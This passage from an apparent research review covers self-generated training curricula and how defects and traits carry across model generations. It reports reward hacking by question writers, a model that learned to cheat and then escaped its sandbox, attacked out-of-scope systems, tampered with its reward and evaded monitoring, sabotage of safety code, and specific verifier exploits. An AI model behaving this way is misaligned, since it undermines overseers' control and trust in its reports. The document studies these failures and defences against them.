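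These percentages are not comparable with R-Zero's, because a random guess is right half the time on a pair of answers but almost never on a mathematics problem. If the two kinds of pair were equally common, about 55 percent of the judge's first-round labels would have agreed with the outside model, which is barely better than chance. The judge could probably tolerate such low agreement because it began as a reward model already trained to compare answers.

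J-Zero kept improving through all ten rounds of the researchers' tests, whereas R-Zero peaked in the second. On benchmarks with checkable answers, the 4-billion-parameter model's average rose from 44.9 to 54.4 with J-Zero, against 49.6 with R-Zero. A version of J-Zero with a frozen judge improved about as much as the full version for three rounds, then levelled off and finished 1.7 points behind on the checkable benchmarks and 4.4 behind on the open-ended ones. This plateau agrees with the theory of filtered synthetic data, in which repeated training can only bring a model closer to the knowledge already in its verifier.

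### How the questions lose variety

*Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) has the fullest measurement of variety and gives two reasons why such loops stall. The first is concept drift, in which a model without outside guidance reinforces its own biases and moves away from what is factually correct. The second is diversity collapse, in which the model's questions converge on familiar and predictable kinds because its underlying knowledge does not change.

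Yu and colleagues tracked the variety of R-Zero's questions with a measure based on distinct pairs of neighbouring words. It fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 training steps. It then rose again, but only because the questions became extremely long, and longer text contains more distinct pairs. An outside model also got more of the questions wrong as training went on, which Yu and colleagues attribute largely to length as well. They call the behaviour reward hacking, because the challenger, the model that writes the questions, made them seem more varied and difficult by making them longer.

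R-Zero already penalizes repetition, and removing the penalty lowered its mathematics average by 3.3 points, but the penalty is not enough. Under its formula, each question in a group of 13 near-copies in a batch of 128 loses only 0.1 of a possible reward of 1, so a challenger could fill the batch with ten such groups and lose very little. The penalty also compares questions only within a batch, so the same kind of question can return in the next one without penalty. Because it compares wording, two questions that need identical reasoning can still count as different.

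### A small anchor of human questions

Yu and colleagues propose a remedy called R-Few, which anchors training to a small set of outside questions. They sample 1 or 5 percent (about 2,300 or 11,600 questions) of WebInstruct, a collection of 232,000 questions with answers gathered from the web. Before writing each question, the challenger sees between zero and five of these as examples. When it sees none, it works as in R-Zero and can explore freely. The solver trains on both the human and the model-written questions, with extra weight on the human ones, and concentrates on those it answers correctly 30 to 70 percent of the time.

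The table gives the average score over nine benchmarks in mathematics and general reasoning.

| Training | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| Absolute Zero | 46.9 | 52.8 |
| R-Zero | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| R-Few, 1% human data | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few, 5% human data | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| SPICE | 51.4 | 55.4 |
| General-Reasoner, all 232,000 questions | 54.3 | 56.0 |

For the larger model, the 5 percent anchor added 3.0 points to R-Zero's result and slightly beat training on the whole collection. For the smaller model, it closed less than half of the gap between R-Zero and training on the whole collection. SPICE, which draws both the challenger's questions and their answers from a body of documents, did better than R-Few on the smaller model and worse on the larger. Yu and colleagues copied the SPICE and Absolute Zero scores from the SPICE paper instead of rerunning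 those methods, so small differences involving those scores may not mean much.

With the anchor, variety and question length stayed steady throughout training while difficulty still rose. The anchor seems to have a larger effect than its size suggests. The earlier calculation of skew assumed that a builder merely copies the previous mix, but here the human questions also change what the builder writes. An experiment that used human questions from one subject at a time supports this. Questions from a given subject usually helped most in that subject, and mathematics questions helped broadly. A developer can therefore steer the curriculum with a few examples, but a lopsided set would presumably skew it.

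Counting distinct word pairs is a crude measure of variety, because a set of questions with many distinct pairs can still consist mostly of quadratic equations. None of these studies compared the mix of task types with an intended mix, which $d_g$ would require.

### Loops without a trained challenger

If training makes the challenger wordy, one option is not to train it. *Direct Self-Evolving Optimization* (Deng, Wang and Wang, 2026) keeps the question-writing model frozen. In each round, that model writes 2,000 questions and then proposes a changed version of each. The solver answers the new version several times, and the method scores how divided the answers are. If the new version scores higher than the old one, it replaces it. If it scores lower by an amount $\Delta$, it still replaces the old one with probability $e^{-\Delta/\beta}$, where $\beta$ controls how strict the selection is.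 With $\beta = 0.2$, a new version that lowers the score from 0.8 to 0.6 would replace the old one 37 percent of the time.

The method, DEO, took 52 to 61 percent less time than R-Zero and reached competitive accuracy on mathematics. It also works with a model that researchers can only query. Accuracy improved further when Claude Haiku 4.5, a commercial model, wrote the questions.

Freezing the builder removes one way defects can accumulate, because the builder cannot pick up habits from round to round. Selection still favours questions on which the solver's answers disagree, and the labels still come from a vote among those answers. It is unclear whether the challenger is worth training. In R-Zero, the 4-billion-parameter model averaged 45.0 in mathematics with an untrained challenger and 49.9 with a trained one, but the gap for the 8-billion-parameter model was only 1.6 points. In R-Few,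 turning off challenger training lowered the mathematics average from 71.0 to 68.0 in the results table, although the accompanying text gives a drop of 1.9 points.

Deng and colleagues also analyze an idealized version of their method, in which training makes the solver's single answers approach the accuracy of the original model's majority vote. Training is not guaranteed to produce answers that the original model could not. In R-Zero's first round, the untrained model answered 48 percent of the questions correctly, while 79 percent of the voted labels were correct, so the solver could gain a lot by becoming more consistent. Where the original model's most common answer is wrong, training makes the solver give that wrong answer more often.

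### Why the results differ

The results of these experiments differ largely because of what each experiment holds fixed. R-Zero rewards its challenger for making questions harder, so the questions get harder each round and label accuracy falls. EasyRL keeps the same pool of tasks throughout, and label accuracy rises except on the hard tasks that remain. A developer who measured label quality on a fixed set of tasks would see improvement in both systems and could miss the decline in the labels the solver was training on.

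The source of the label also determines how hard the tasks can safely be. *Absolute Zero* (2025) trains one model to propose and solve coding tasks, and gets the correct answers by running the code. According to Yu, Liang and colleagues, its challenger earns $1-\hat p$ for any task solved at least once, where $\hat p$ is now the solver's true success rate. A task solved once in ten tries earns 0.9, but would earn 0.2 under R-Zero's formula. R-Zero has to avoid the hardest questions because its labels come from voting, which would make the label for such a task almost worthless. Labels from running the code stay correct however rarely the solver succeeds.

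Correct labels do not keep the tasks varied, though. Yu, Liang and colleagues list Absolute Zero and R-Zero among the methods that often plateau early, which they attribute to drift and lost variety. Executing the code keeps the answers correct but doesn't affect which tasks the model writes. Outside material did better at keeping tasks varied, with R-Few using human examples and SPICE using documents.

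For model-built environments, this suggests that running code can keep $p_g$ low while $d_g$ rises. These environments usually resemble Absolute Zero more than R-Zero, because their verifiers execute code. But a model-written test suite is a weaker check than running a program whose output defines the answer, because the tests may be incomplete.

### How far these rounds are from generations

Nearly all of these models have between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the models that developers use to build environments. In R-Zero, larger models lasted longer before declining, which is mildly encouraging. But at most four model sizes and a few rounds give little basis for extrapolating to much larger models.

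Most of the tasks are mathematics problems with short answers, which leave little room for exploits. A solver cannot edit the verifier or read leaked answers, and the main way to earn reward without doing the work is to repeat its usual wrong answer. *Dr. Zero* (2026) extends the use of self-written tasks to models that search for information, and *MM-Zero* (2026) extends it to questions about images. *MM-Zero* adds a third role, a coder, that writes programs to draw the pictures. This is a step towards building software for a task, and *MM-Zero*'s benchmark scores improved.

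The experiments usually last three to five rounds, though J-Zero runs for ten. Each round contains about 15 steps of solver training, so the final solver is a lightly adjusted version of the first. At the end of a full generation, the solver takes over as builder, which never happens in most of these systems. R-Zero's one-model variant and Absolute Zero come closest, but neither makes a new model the builder.

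## Experiments on what flawed training teaches the next builder

Deleting flawed training environments may not undo their effects, because a solver trained in them keeps what it learned when it becomes the next builder. Some experiments test whether a model continues to cheat after the environment where it learned to cheat is removed. Others test whether a trait can pass to a new model through data that looks harmless.

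### Cheating outside the environments that taught it

*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) reports an experiment on two models with different character training, one based on assigned rules and the other on rules grounded in values. Both went through reinforcement learning in environments that rewarded cheating, and were then tested on Impossible-LiveCodeBench, a set of coding tasks whose tests conflict with the instructions, so passing them requires cheating. The cheating rate was 52 percent for the model with assigned rules and 13 percent for the one with value-grounded rules. After ordinary coding training, the rates were 0.5 and 6.4 percent, respectively. The models had tools in the flawed environments but not in this test, so the cheating carried over to a different setting.

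The same flawed training produced four times as much cheating in one model as in the other, so the number of defects in a curriculum does not by itself predict how the next builder will behave. Ordinary coding training also increased lying, although nobody had made its tasks hackable on purpose. The rate of lying on MASK, a test of honesty, rose from about 18 percent in both models to 25 percent in one and 23 percent in the other.

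### Eighty hackable environments

In August 2026, Anthropic reported a similar experiment on a Claude Opus-sized model. Researchers gathered 80 real training environments that Anthropic's monitoring or quality reviews had found to be hackable, and trained the model on them with large-scale reinforcement learning. They considered the resulting model, Hacker-Opus, a plausible example of what production training might have produced without the company's efforts to prevent and detect reward hacking.

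Hacker-Opus learned to cheat during training and then did worse things in new situations. In simulated security tests, some of which drew on real incidents at AI companies, it broke out of its sandbox, attacked systems outside the permitted scope and tampered with its own reward. Another language model simulated the result of every action, so the tests touched no real systems. Hacker-Opus also repeatedly tried to evade safety monitoring so that it could cheat on a task. In its chain of thought, it expressed a strong desire to satisfy the grader.

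The starting checkpoint, saved before the model had learned to hack, never carried out unauthorized attacks in the simulations. Several of Anthropic's public models also misbehaved less than the trained model. The comparison with the checkpoint is stronger evidence, because the two models differ only in the hackable training. However, every environment in the experiment was hackable, whereas a real curriculum would mix a few such environments with many sound ones. The experiment does not establish how small a share of hackable environments would have the same effect. Anthropic does not believe that cheating in training is the only cause of misbehaviour in its models.

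Hacker-Opus appeared aligned in ordinary alignment tests, which had no clear grader and offered no reward for misbehaving. A developer who relied on such tests to choose its next builder could therefore pick a model like this one. When Anthropic examined security incidents involving its production models, it similarly found that audits before release had not warned of misalignment this severe. It has since added tests that target the behaviour directly, including a misconfigured hacking exercise with no solution inside the permitted scope. Unlike an ordinary conversation, such an exercise gives the model a reason to break the rules.

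The researchers found no evidence that Hacker-Opus sabotaged research, tried to preserve itself or sought reward beyond the current task. This suggests it would not deliberately plant exploits for its successor, because a model that cares only about its present reward gains nothing by doing so. But building environments can itself be a scored task, as it is at DeepSeek, and a model pursuing that score could pass on any defect the checks miss, even without intending harm. This is an inference from how the model behaved in other tasks.

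### An earlier experiment that found sabotage

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025), also from Anthropic, studied models that learned to cheat in the company's real coding environments. The models then misbehaved in unrelated tests, a pattern researchers call emergent misalignment. The misbehaviour included sabotaging AI safety research code.

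Sabotage would affect the carry-over factor, $m = a(1-c)$, by lowering the catch rate $c$. Suppose each defect would cause two others if nobody checked ($a = 2$), and the checks catch 60 percent. The factor is then 0.8, and the defective share levels off. If the builder also writes the checks and secretly disables a quarter of them, the catch rate falls to 45 percent and the factor rises to 1.1, so defects accumulate even though the builder has written no additional exploits.

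The two experiments differ in how the models learned about cheating. MacDiarmid and colleagues told their models about particular exploits in advance, either in the prompt or through synthetic documents read before reinforcement learning. The 2026 experiment used a wider set of environments whose flaws had arisen in the company's ordinary work. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) gives evidence that this difference matters. The team, at the UK AI Security Institute, repeated MacDiarmid and colleagues' experiment with four open models, two from the Olmo family and two from GPT-OSS. In two of the four, training on about 70,000 synthetic documents about reward hacking raised the misalignment score before any reinforcement learning.

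In the replication, the models cheated consistently, but misalignment varied. When the prompt described the exploits and asked the models not to use them, all four learned to use them at most training settings. When the knowledge came only from documents, the Olmo models learned to cheat and the GPT-OSS models did not. In the worst of the document runs, the misalignment score averaged 12.8 percent across six tests. Much of this came from a 65 percent rate on the test of whether the model would frame a colleague. The test closest to weakening a detector measured whether the model would disrupt a monitor, and its rates in the listed runs ranged from 1 to 18 percent.

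Golechha and colleagues used smaller models and different environments than Anthropic did, and they changed some of the grading. Their results therefore do not refute Anthropic's, but they suggest that a developer cannot assume a cheating solver will become a saboteur.

### A model that teaches itself from safe answers

Cheating leaves a trace in the logs, but *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang, October 2026) describes a decline that starts from harmless answers. In self-distillation, a model acts as both teacher and student. The teacher sees extra context, such as feedback, and the student learns to answer as the teacher would, without seeing that context. In the recursive version, the updated student becomes the teacher for the next step.

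The researchers used two open models, Qwen3 14B and Phi-4 14B, and 20 harmful requests that both models refused or answered safely. In the version with the largest effect, the model answered a request with the word "Excellent" attached, and was then trained to give the same answer to the request without that word. All the trained models in the table used this version. The table gives the share of the 440 unsafe questions in SORRY-Bench that each model complied with. None of these questions appeared in training.

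| Training requests | Qwen3 14B | Phi-4 14B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31% | 26% |
| 20 harmful | 97% | 94% |
| 5 harmful, 15 random benign | 72% | 90% |
| Benign only, specially selected | 83% | 70% |

Qwen3 reached 97 percent after only six passes through the 20 requests, or 120 small updates. The figures are close to the peak because the researchers used held-out questions to pick the point in training where compliance was highest. They also excluded models that produced nonsense in more than 5 percent of their answers, as models eventually do with longer training.

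Several controls narrow down the cause. With the cue "Do not help with my request", compliance fell or stayed about the same. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same 20 safe answers slightly lowered it. Compliance also did not rise when the teacher was frozen at its original version, so the effect depended on the recursion. Random benign requests alone did not cause misalignment. To find benign requests that did, the researchers estimated how far one update on each request would push the model towards unsafe answers, and kept the highest-scoring ones. This selection needed an already misaligned model as a guide, so a developer is unlikely to reproduce it by accident.

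Abdel Sadek and colleagues suspect that the cue slightly shifts the probabilities of the first few words of an answer and that recursion amplifies the shift. A simplified calculation shows why a frozen teacher would behave differently. Let $o_0$ be the initial odds that an answer opens in a compliant way, and suppose that the cue multiplies these odds by $k$ and that the student matches its teacher fully at each step. With a frozen teacher, the odds stop at $k\,o_0$. With recursion, they become

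$$o_n = k^n\, o_0$$

after $n$ steps. If the initial odds are 1 to 99 and $k$ is 1.05, a frozen teacher leaves the probability of a compliant opening at about 1 percent. Recursion raises it to 2.6 percent after 20 steps and 78 percent after 120. The calculation does not explain why $k$ should be above 1 for "Excellent", which at first left the models as cautious as before or made them more so. The researchers leave open which cues have this effect.

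The effect grew with model size across the Qwen3 family. Compliance fell slightly in the 0.6-billion-parameter model but rose by 64 points in the 32-billion-parameter model. The researchers attribute this to larger models responding more strongly to context. The trend is worrying because the models that build environments are larger still, although none of the experiments went beyond 32 billion parameters. Scores on mathematics and instruction-following stayed about the same, so a developer comparing candidate builders by capability alone would not notice the change in compliance.

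In a more realistic version, a simulated user replaced the fixed cue. The user gave only friendly feedback and had instructions to accept refusals, yet Qwen3's compliance rose from 31 percent to as much as 64 percent.

Recursive self-distillation shows that a model line can deteriorate even when an inspector would have approved all the data at the start. Inspecting environments one at a time would likewise miss a defect in the mix of tasks. Because recursive self-distillation involves no tasks with verifiers, it provides no evidence about how exploits spread.

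### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Self-distillation can create a trait that the first model lacked. Other experiments start with a teacher that already has a trait and test whether training a student on its data passes the trait on. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises the original finding of subliminal learning. For example, researchers prompt a model to be obsessed with cats while it continues sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those sequences sometimes shows a preference for cats, although the data never mentions them.

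Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, passed a tendency to cheat from one model to others through number sequences. They altered the internal activity of a 27-billion-parameter model so that it tried to hack a chess program in nearly every game. The model could win only by hacking, for example by overwriting the state of the board. It then generated 100,000 number sequences, and three copies of the original model trained on them. The copies tried to hack in 58.3 percent of games, compared with 10.9 percent for the original model. Control models trained on numbers from ordinary or randomly altered models did so in at most 7.3 percent.

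Besides the numbers, the students could learn from the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely next tokens, which they were trained to match. These probabilities carry much more information than finished text. In a separate experiment on counting letters, a student from a different model family gained nothing from the teacher's data. Dubiński and colleagues call their results an existence proof and do not claim that such transfer matters in production training.

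Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) used data closer to what developers keep from earlier runs in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*. They trained a teacher model to prefer deleting things when it could archive or suspend them. The teacher then worked through safe tasks, and they discarded every log that matched any of 25 deletion-related word patterns or named a destructive tool. A student model trained on the remaining logs chose a destructive action first in 35.5 percent of ambiguous tasks, compared with 1.2 percent for the untrained model.

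Some of that increase came from distillation itself, which also made a control student more destructive. This general effect vanished in a second test, where the agent could look around before acting. In that test, the other student irreversibly destroyed something in 33.9 percent of episodes, compared with 6.4 percent for the untrained model. Results varied between training runs, from 8.8 to 59.8 percent in the single-step test.

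The number of discarded logs was a warning sign that the surviving logs lacked. In the main experiments, the filter removed between 155 and 336 of each biased teacher's 400 logs, but at most 3 of a control teacher's. Dang and colleagues note that checking examples one by one can miss a signal that remains in the filtered collection as a whole. In model-built environments, a sudden rise in the share that fails a check may likewise be a warning about the builder, even if the rest look fine.

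Broad traits seem to pass from teacher models to students more easily than narrow ones. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026), behaviour associated with benchmarks passed to students even through number sequences. The researchers also gave teachers a backdoor, a hidden rule to refuse whenever a trigger appeared. The teachers followed it almost perfectly, but students trained on their finished text inherited little of it. Students trained on the teachers' probabilities inherited substantially more. A builder normally hands over finished text and code, so it is more likely to pass on a general readiness to cheat than a rule that applies only in special circumstances.

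One reason to doubt that this route matters much for environments is that the effect may depend on the training method. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to low-rank fine-tuning, which trains a small addition to the weights instead of the weights themselves. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the effect disappears in the LoRA study when all the weights are trained. This objection does not apply to the self-distillation experiments, which did update all the weights.

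The other reason is specific to reinforcement learning, where a solver reads the builder's task description but trains on its own attempts, so it never learns to imitate the builder's text. Hidden traits would therefore mostly pass to the solver through material it does imitate, such as worked solutions or logs of earlier runs.

### A trait followed for ten generations

Vo and colleagues extended this kind of experiment from one handover between models to ten. They trained three copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to prefer owls. Each copy then continued number sequences, and a filter removed everything except digits and punctuation. A fresh copy of the base model trained on what remained, then produced the numbers for the next model, and so on for ten generations.

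The teachers mentioned owls in every answer to questions that asked them to choose an animal. The rate was 55.6 percent in the first generation trained on numbers and 21.1 percent in the tenth. The base model never mentioned owls in 300 answers. After the initial drop, the rate fell by about a tenth per generation on average (a carry-over factor of 0.9). The losses got smaller towards the end of the chain, so ten generations are too few to tell whether the trait dies out or settles at a low level.

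When the researchers removed the model's default system prompt (standing instructions that had been present throughout training), the tenth-generation models stopped mentioning owls, but their internal activity was still shifted in the direction of the original teachers. The researchers then added the difference in internal activity between the tenth-generation models and the base model to an untouched base model, which mentioned owls in 19 percent of its answers even without the system prompt. The trait was still present in the tenth generation but did not show without the system prompt, just as Hacker-Opus looked aligned when there was no grader.

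The three chains are not typical. Vo and colleagues selected two of them because an unusually large share of their teachers' output passed the filter. Among eight teachers that differed only in their random starting point, this share ranged from 1.5 to 96.5 percent. In another chain, the teacher wrote mostly text, so the filter removed nearly all of its output and the trait died out. The researchers also studied only a harmless trait in one small model.

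### Restarting or continuing

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, seeded a model with one of seven traits, including sycophancy, misanthropy and superstitious optimism, then fine-tuned each new model on its predecessor's output. Here the data could show the trait openly. When every new model started from the same initial weights, traits mostly persisted or decayed, and with enough data some lasted at least 20 cycles. Amplification, which the researchers defined as a rise of at least 15 points on a 100-point scale by the fourth cycle or later, occurred in 12 of 270 trials with document training. It was also fragile, and in one case using 26 seed examples instead of 24 turned strong growth into decay. The amplified models usually became incoherent, and one answered almost entirely in emojis.

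Preference training, which teaches a model to favour one answer over another, gave a different result when the weights carried over from cycle to cycle. The researchers marked the latest model's answers as preferred and the initial model's as rejected, and the traits reliably grew, in some runs to an extreme. When each cycle restarted from the initial model, the growth mostly vanished. Pairing the answers this way favours the traits by design, because only the preferred answers have them. Reinforcement learning likewise favours exploits, because attempts that use them earn more reward.

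The self-distillation results fit this pattern, because they also carried the same weights from one step to the next. A developer that starts each generation from a newly pretrained model is closer to the restart experiments, and one that keeps training an existing model is closer to the cases with growth. Restarting limits only what passes through the weights. It doesn't fix flawed environments that the developer reuses or stop a builder from writing new ones.

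### When the earlier model is the grader

An earlier model can also influence its successor by scoring the successor's attempts. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes training that used a teacher model's probabilities as the reward. Before training, the researchers ranked the student's answers by how highly the teacher rated them. In one setup, the highest-rated answers were also the most often correct. In another, which used the small model Qwen3-4B, the pattern reversed. Faulty answers were rare, but the teacher rated them highly, and training made them more common until the student's performance collapsed.

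Replacing the teacher with larger models from the same family, including Qwen3-30B-A3B, produced a similar failure. Excluding the faulty answers from training let the student recover, and a student that started with cleaner answers avoided the problem. The grader's mistake did little harm until training made the faulty answers common. A model that scores environments could have similar blind spots, and a check on typical attempts would probably miss them.

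### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have taken a solver trained in flawed environments, had it build the next curriculum, and counted the defects in that curriculum. Anthropic only trained and tested a solver. Vo and colleagues followed a trait through ten models, but those models generated only numbers. Golechha and colleagues measured whether cheating models would disrupt a monitor, not whether they would write a weak one by mistake.

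None of these experiments provides an estimate of $a$ in the recurrence, so it is unknown how much a habit of cheating affects the way a model writes verifiers. The value would be large if models that cheat as solvers write weak tests, and could be close to zero if they can identify which shortcuts to block.

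## Experiments on finding and repairing flawed environments

Several experiments have measured the catch rate $c$ in the carry-over factor $m = a(1-c)$, but $a$ is unknown. These experiments are the main evidence that a line of models can correct its own environments.

### Defects in first drafts

For *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, a language model wrote 500 websites for training web agents in six areas, including shopping, banking and healthcare. The average site had 12.4 defects, of which 4.9 blocked a task. Wrong content and broken links were the most common defects. Missing controls and missing steps were rarer but more likely to make a task impossible. The researchers then compared several ways of checking and repairing the same sites.

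| Check before training | Defects per site | Tasks with a workable path | Human success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.4 | 48.6% | 36.9% |
| Fixed rules | 9.8 | 53.2% | 27.2% |
| One review by a model | 6.2 | 70.4% | 54.3% |
| Majority of five reviews | 5.8 | 79.6% | 69.1% |
| Full method | 3.3 | 94.8% | 91.4% |

The fixed rules dealt with problems such as unreachable pages and invalid records but missed most gaps in the workflow. People also succeeded less often on sites repaired with these rules than on the raw sites, so a repair can improve an environment on one measure and worsen it on another.

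A majority vote of five reviews removed 53 percent of the defects, barely more than the 50 percent that a single review removed, although it did better on defects that blocked tasks. We would expect this pattern when copies of a reviewer miss the same defects.

The full method turns each site into an explicit list of pages, links, database records and tasks. Programs check the links and records, and separate model reviewers check structure, content, consistency and whether each task can be finished. Repair starts with the defects that others depend on, and then the cycle repeats. Most of the gain came in the first three rounds, and a site took 18 minutes on average.

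These results give a rough estimate of how much checking lowers the carry-over factor in the recurrence. If each defect would cause two others without any checks, the factor would be 1.6 with the fixed rules, 1.0 with a single review and 0.5 with the full method. The number of defects from the same builder could therefore grow or shrink, depending only on how well its work is checked.

The calculation covers only defects that stop correct work from succeeding, not those that let incorrect work earn reward. Even for ordinary defects, the count can miss problems that affect training. When the researchers removed the check on changes to a site's database, the sites still averaged only 3.4 defects and 93.9 percent of tasks still had a workable path, but the success rate of agents trained on them fell from 58.7 to 48.1 percent.

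Other pipelines also find flaws in many first drafts. In *RSI-Forge* (2026), Claude Opus 5 turned research papers into environments, and 79 percent of the 180 accepted environments needed at least one revision after failing a check. The same model wrote, reproduced and reviewed each environment in separate sessions, so mistakes it makes every time would remain.

*WorkFactory* (2026) reports the number of repairs for each of 5,000 office-style tasks. About 30 percent had a blocking flaw. The first repair fixed two-thirds of these tasks, the second fixed three-quarters of the rest, and the third fixed four-fifths of those still flawed. The pipeline dropped the remaining 24 tasks. Later repairs were therefore about as effective as the first, at least on flaws the checker could detect.

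An environment that no solver completes may be too hard, or it may be broken. *LegoEnv* (2026) distinguishes these cases by attempting a repair. An agent examined 100 environments that a teacher model had never solved and repaired 68 of them. Of these, 51 passed a review, and the teacher then solved 44. Unless the repairs made the tasks easier, nearly half of the 100 environments had been broken rather than too hard. In another test, a repair agent fixed 188 of 203 environments that would not build and broke none of the 90 that already worked.

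### Weaker models hardening verifiers against stronger ones

Exploits are harder to remove than broken links because the builder has to anticipate a solver that may become more capable than itself. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a weaker model can compensate for being less capable by using more computing time.

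They first measured how common exploits are. They told three leading models to pass 1,860 command-line tasks from five benchmarks without doing the work. The models could not see the verifiers. They succeeded on 409 tasks, or 22 percent, including 47 of the 89 tasks in Terminal Bench 2.0, a widely used benchmark. Some tasks had several unrelated exploits, so fixing one left others usable.

The hardening method begins by moving the verifier into a separate sandbox, which receives only the files it needs for scoring. This stops a solver from tampering with the verifier directly. The weaker model then alternates between two roles, attacker and fixer. The attacker, which can read the verifier's code, tries to earn full reward without doing the task. When it succeeds, the fixer examines the attack and changes the verifier or the list of files passed to the sandbox. The attacker then tries again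 on the repaired version, for up to 15 rounds.

In one graphics-processor task, the attacker gave correct results when the verifier checked correctness and worthless results when it measured speed. The fixer made the verifier check every timed run. Once that exploit was blocked, the attacker computed the answer once and reused it, so the fixer gave every run a new input.

GPT-5.6-Luna, a smaller relative of GPT-5.6-Sol, hardened Terminal Bench and SETA, a collection of automatically generated command-line tasks. GPT-5.6-Terra hardened KernelBench, where the task is to write fast programs for graphics processors. Three stronger models that had taken no part in the hardening then attacked the hardened environments. Claude Opus 5 was usually the most successful attacker, and the table gives the share of its attempts that succeeded before and after hardening.

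| Benchmark | Cheating, verifier hidden | Cheating, verifier visible | Honest work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench, 102 tasks | 69.9 → 12.1% | 99.3 → 63.1% | 93.1 → 91.2% |
| KernelBench, 53 tasks | 93.1 → 0.0% | 98.1 → 81.1% | 98.7 → 98.1% |
| SETA, 155 tasks | 90.1 → 35.1% | 98.9 → 74.2% | 95.3 → 90.3% |

Hardening helped a great deal when attackers could not see the verifier, but much less when they could. Given three attempts per task with the verifier visible, Opus 5 still found at least one exploit on 72 percent of the Terminal Bench tasks, 89 percent of the KernelBench tasks and 87 percent of the SETA tasks. SETA, the closest of the three to a model-built curriculum, had the most exploits left when the verifier was hidden.

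These figures imply very different catch rates. Of the 295 tasks that Opus 5 could initially exploit with the verifier hidden, 201 (68 percent) resisted all three attempts after hardening. If each exploit would otherwise cause two more, that catch rate gives a carry-over factor of 0.6. With the verifier visible, only 28 percent of the Terminal Bench tasks resisted, which gives a factor of 1.4 under the same assumption.

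A solver in training falls somewhere between these cases. It usually cannot read the verifier, but it gets far more than three attempts. An exploit that works once in a hundred tries has a 3 percent chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts, and a 95 percent chance in 300. Zeng and colleagues did not train any model on the hardened environments, so it is unknown how many of the remaining exploits a solver would find during training.

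The weaker model's main advantage was that it could read the verifier. When it couldn't, Opus 5's success rate against visible verifiers on Terminal Bench ended at 91.2 percent instead of 63.1 percent. Access to the verifier's code is a practical example of the advantage overseers need in nested oversight.

More computing time also helped, with diminishing returns. The same success rate was 96.1 percent once the verifier had its own sandbox, 76.8 percent after two rounds of repair and 63.1 percent after fifteen. With the verifier hidden, results improved little after the fifth round. The procedure can also stop once the weak attacker finds nothing more, even though a stronger one might. At \$1.45 to \$4.42 per task, a developer could still afford to run it on thousands of environments.

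### Checking that a repair does no harm

A repair has to let honest work pass, because the easiest way to stop cheating is to make a verifier reject almost everything. Zeng and colleagues applied three checks, called validation gates, to each repair. First, a reviewer rejected any repair that weakened a real requirement or changed what counted as finishing the task. The system then replayed stored solutions known to be legitimate, and all had to pass. Finally, a new solver had to complete the task from the original instructions alone.

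Without these gates, attacks on Terminal Bench fell further, to 57.5 percent, but the success rate of honest work fell from 91.2 to 71.2 percent. In effect, the unchecked repairs closed some exploits by breaking the tasks.

Each gate catches a different kind of mistake. One repair passed the replay of all 11 stored solutions but failed when the new solver organised its program differently, using a file that the repaired verifier no longer received. The fixer restored the file and kept the protection. In the invented spreadsheet example, a new solver whose correct total rounds to the nearest thousand would have exposed the fault in B's repair in the same way.

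### Looking for flaws before training

Hardening needs a capable attacker, but a simpler search can find many ordinary bugs. Verifier fuzzing generates many deliberately wrong answers and counts how many the verifier accepts. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) applies this to small verifiers with built-in mistakes, such as accepting the first number anywhere in an answer or counting printed text as a working program.

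The flawed verifiers accepted 83 percent of the wrong mathematics answers, 87 percent of the wrong software commands and 56 percent of the wrong programs. Stricter versions accepted none of them. One or two changes accounted for most of the improvement. Requiring a clearly marked final answer cut the acceptance rate for wrong mathematics answers from 83 to 23 percent. For wrong programs, ignoring printed text cut the rate from 55 to 26 percent, and adding hidden tests cut it to zero.

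These bugs were easy to find. Using only the reward as feedback, a random search through prepared answers found an exploit in the mathematics verifier within two tries in 94 of 100 trials.

Stricter verification has a drawback here too. Among existing open-source checkers, one accepted 10 of 60 wrong mathematics answers. Another accepted none but could read only 76 percent of the answers, compared with 90 percent for the first. The zero error rate of Ray's strict verifiers also covers only the kinds of wrong answers he thought to generate. Fuzzing is an easy way to remove known mistakes, but it gives little protection against exploits that nobody has imagined.

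A developer who finds more flaws than it can fix has to decide which to fix first. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, offer a simple rule for this. A solver can learn an exploit only if it tries it and the verifier rewards it. The expected number of rewarded cheats per training step, which they call exposure, is therefore

$$N \times p \times f,$$

where $N$ is the number of attempts per step, $p$ is the share of attempts in which the starting model uses the exploit, and $f$ is the share of those that the verifier wrongly accepts.

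Suppose a model makes 256 attempts per step. It uses one exploit in 2 percent of them, and the verifier accepts 60 percent of those cheats, so the exposure is about 3.1 accepted cheats per step. It uses a second exploit in 0.5 percent of attempts, and the verifier accepts 90 percent of those, so the exposure is about 1.2. The first exploit should spread sooner, but a test of the verifier alone would wrongly rank the second as the greater risk because its cheats are accepted more often.

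The researchers tested the rule on a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics with other models as judges. They had added 14 kinds of empty or meaningless answer to its earlier training data in varying amounts. The model learned to exploit the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in all 12 the first exploit to spread was the one with the highest exposure. That exploit had the highest acceptance rate in only 6 of the 12 runs and was the model's most frequent exploit in only 2. The researchers also recorded predictions in advance for six runs that used just two kinds of bad answer, and the rule correctly predicted the first exploit in all six.

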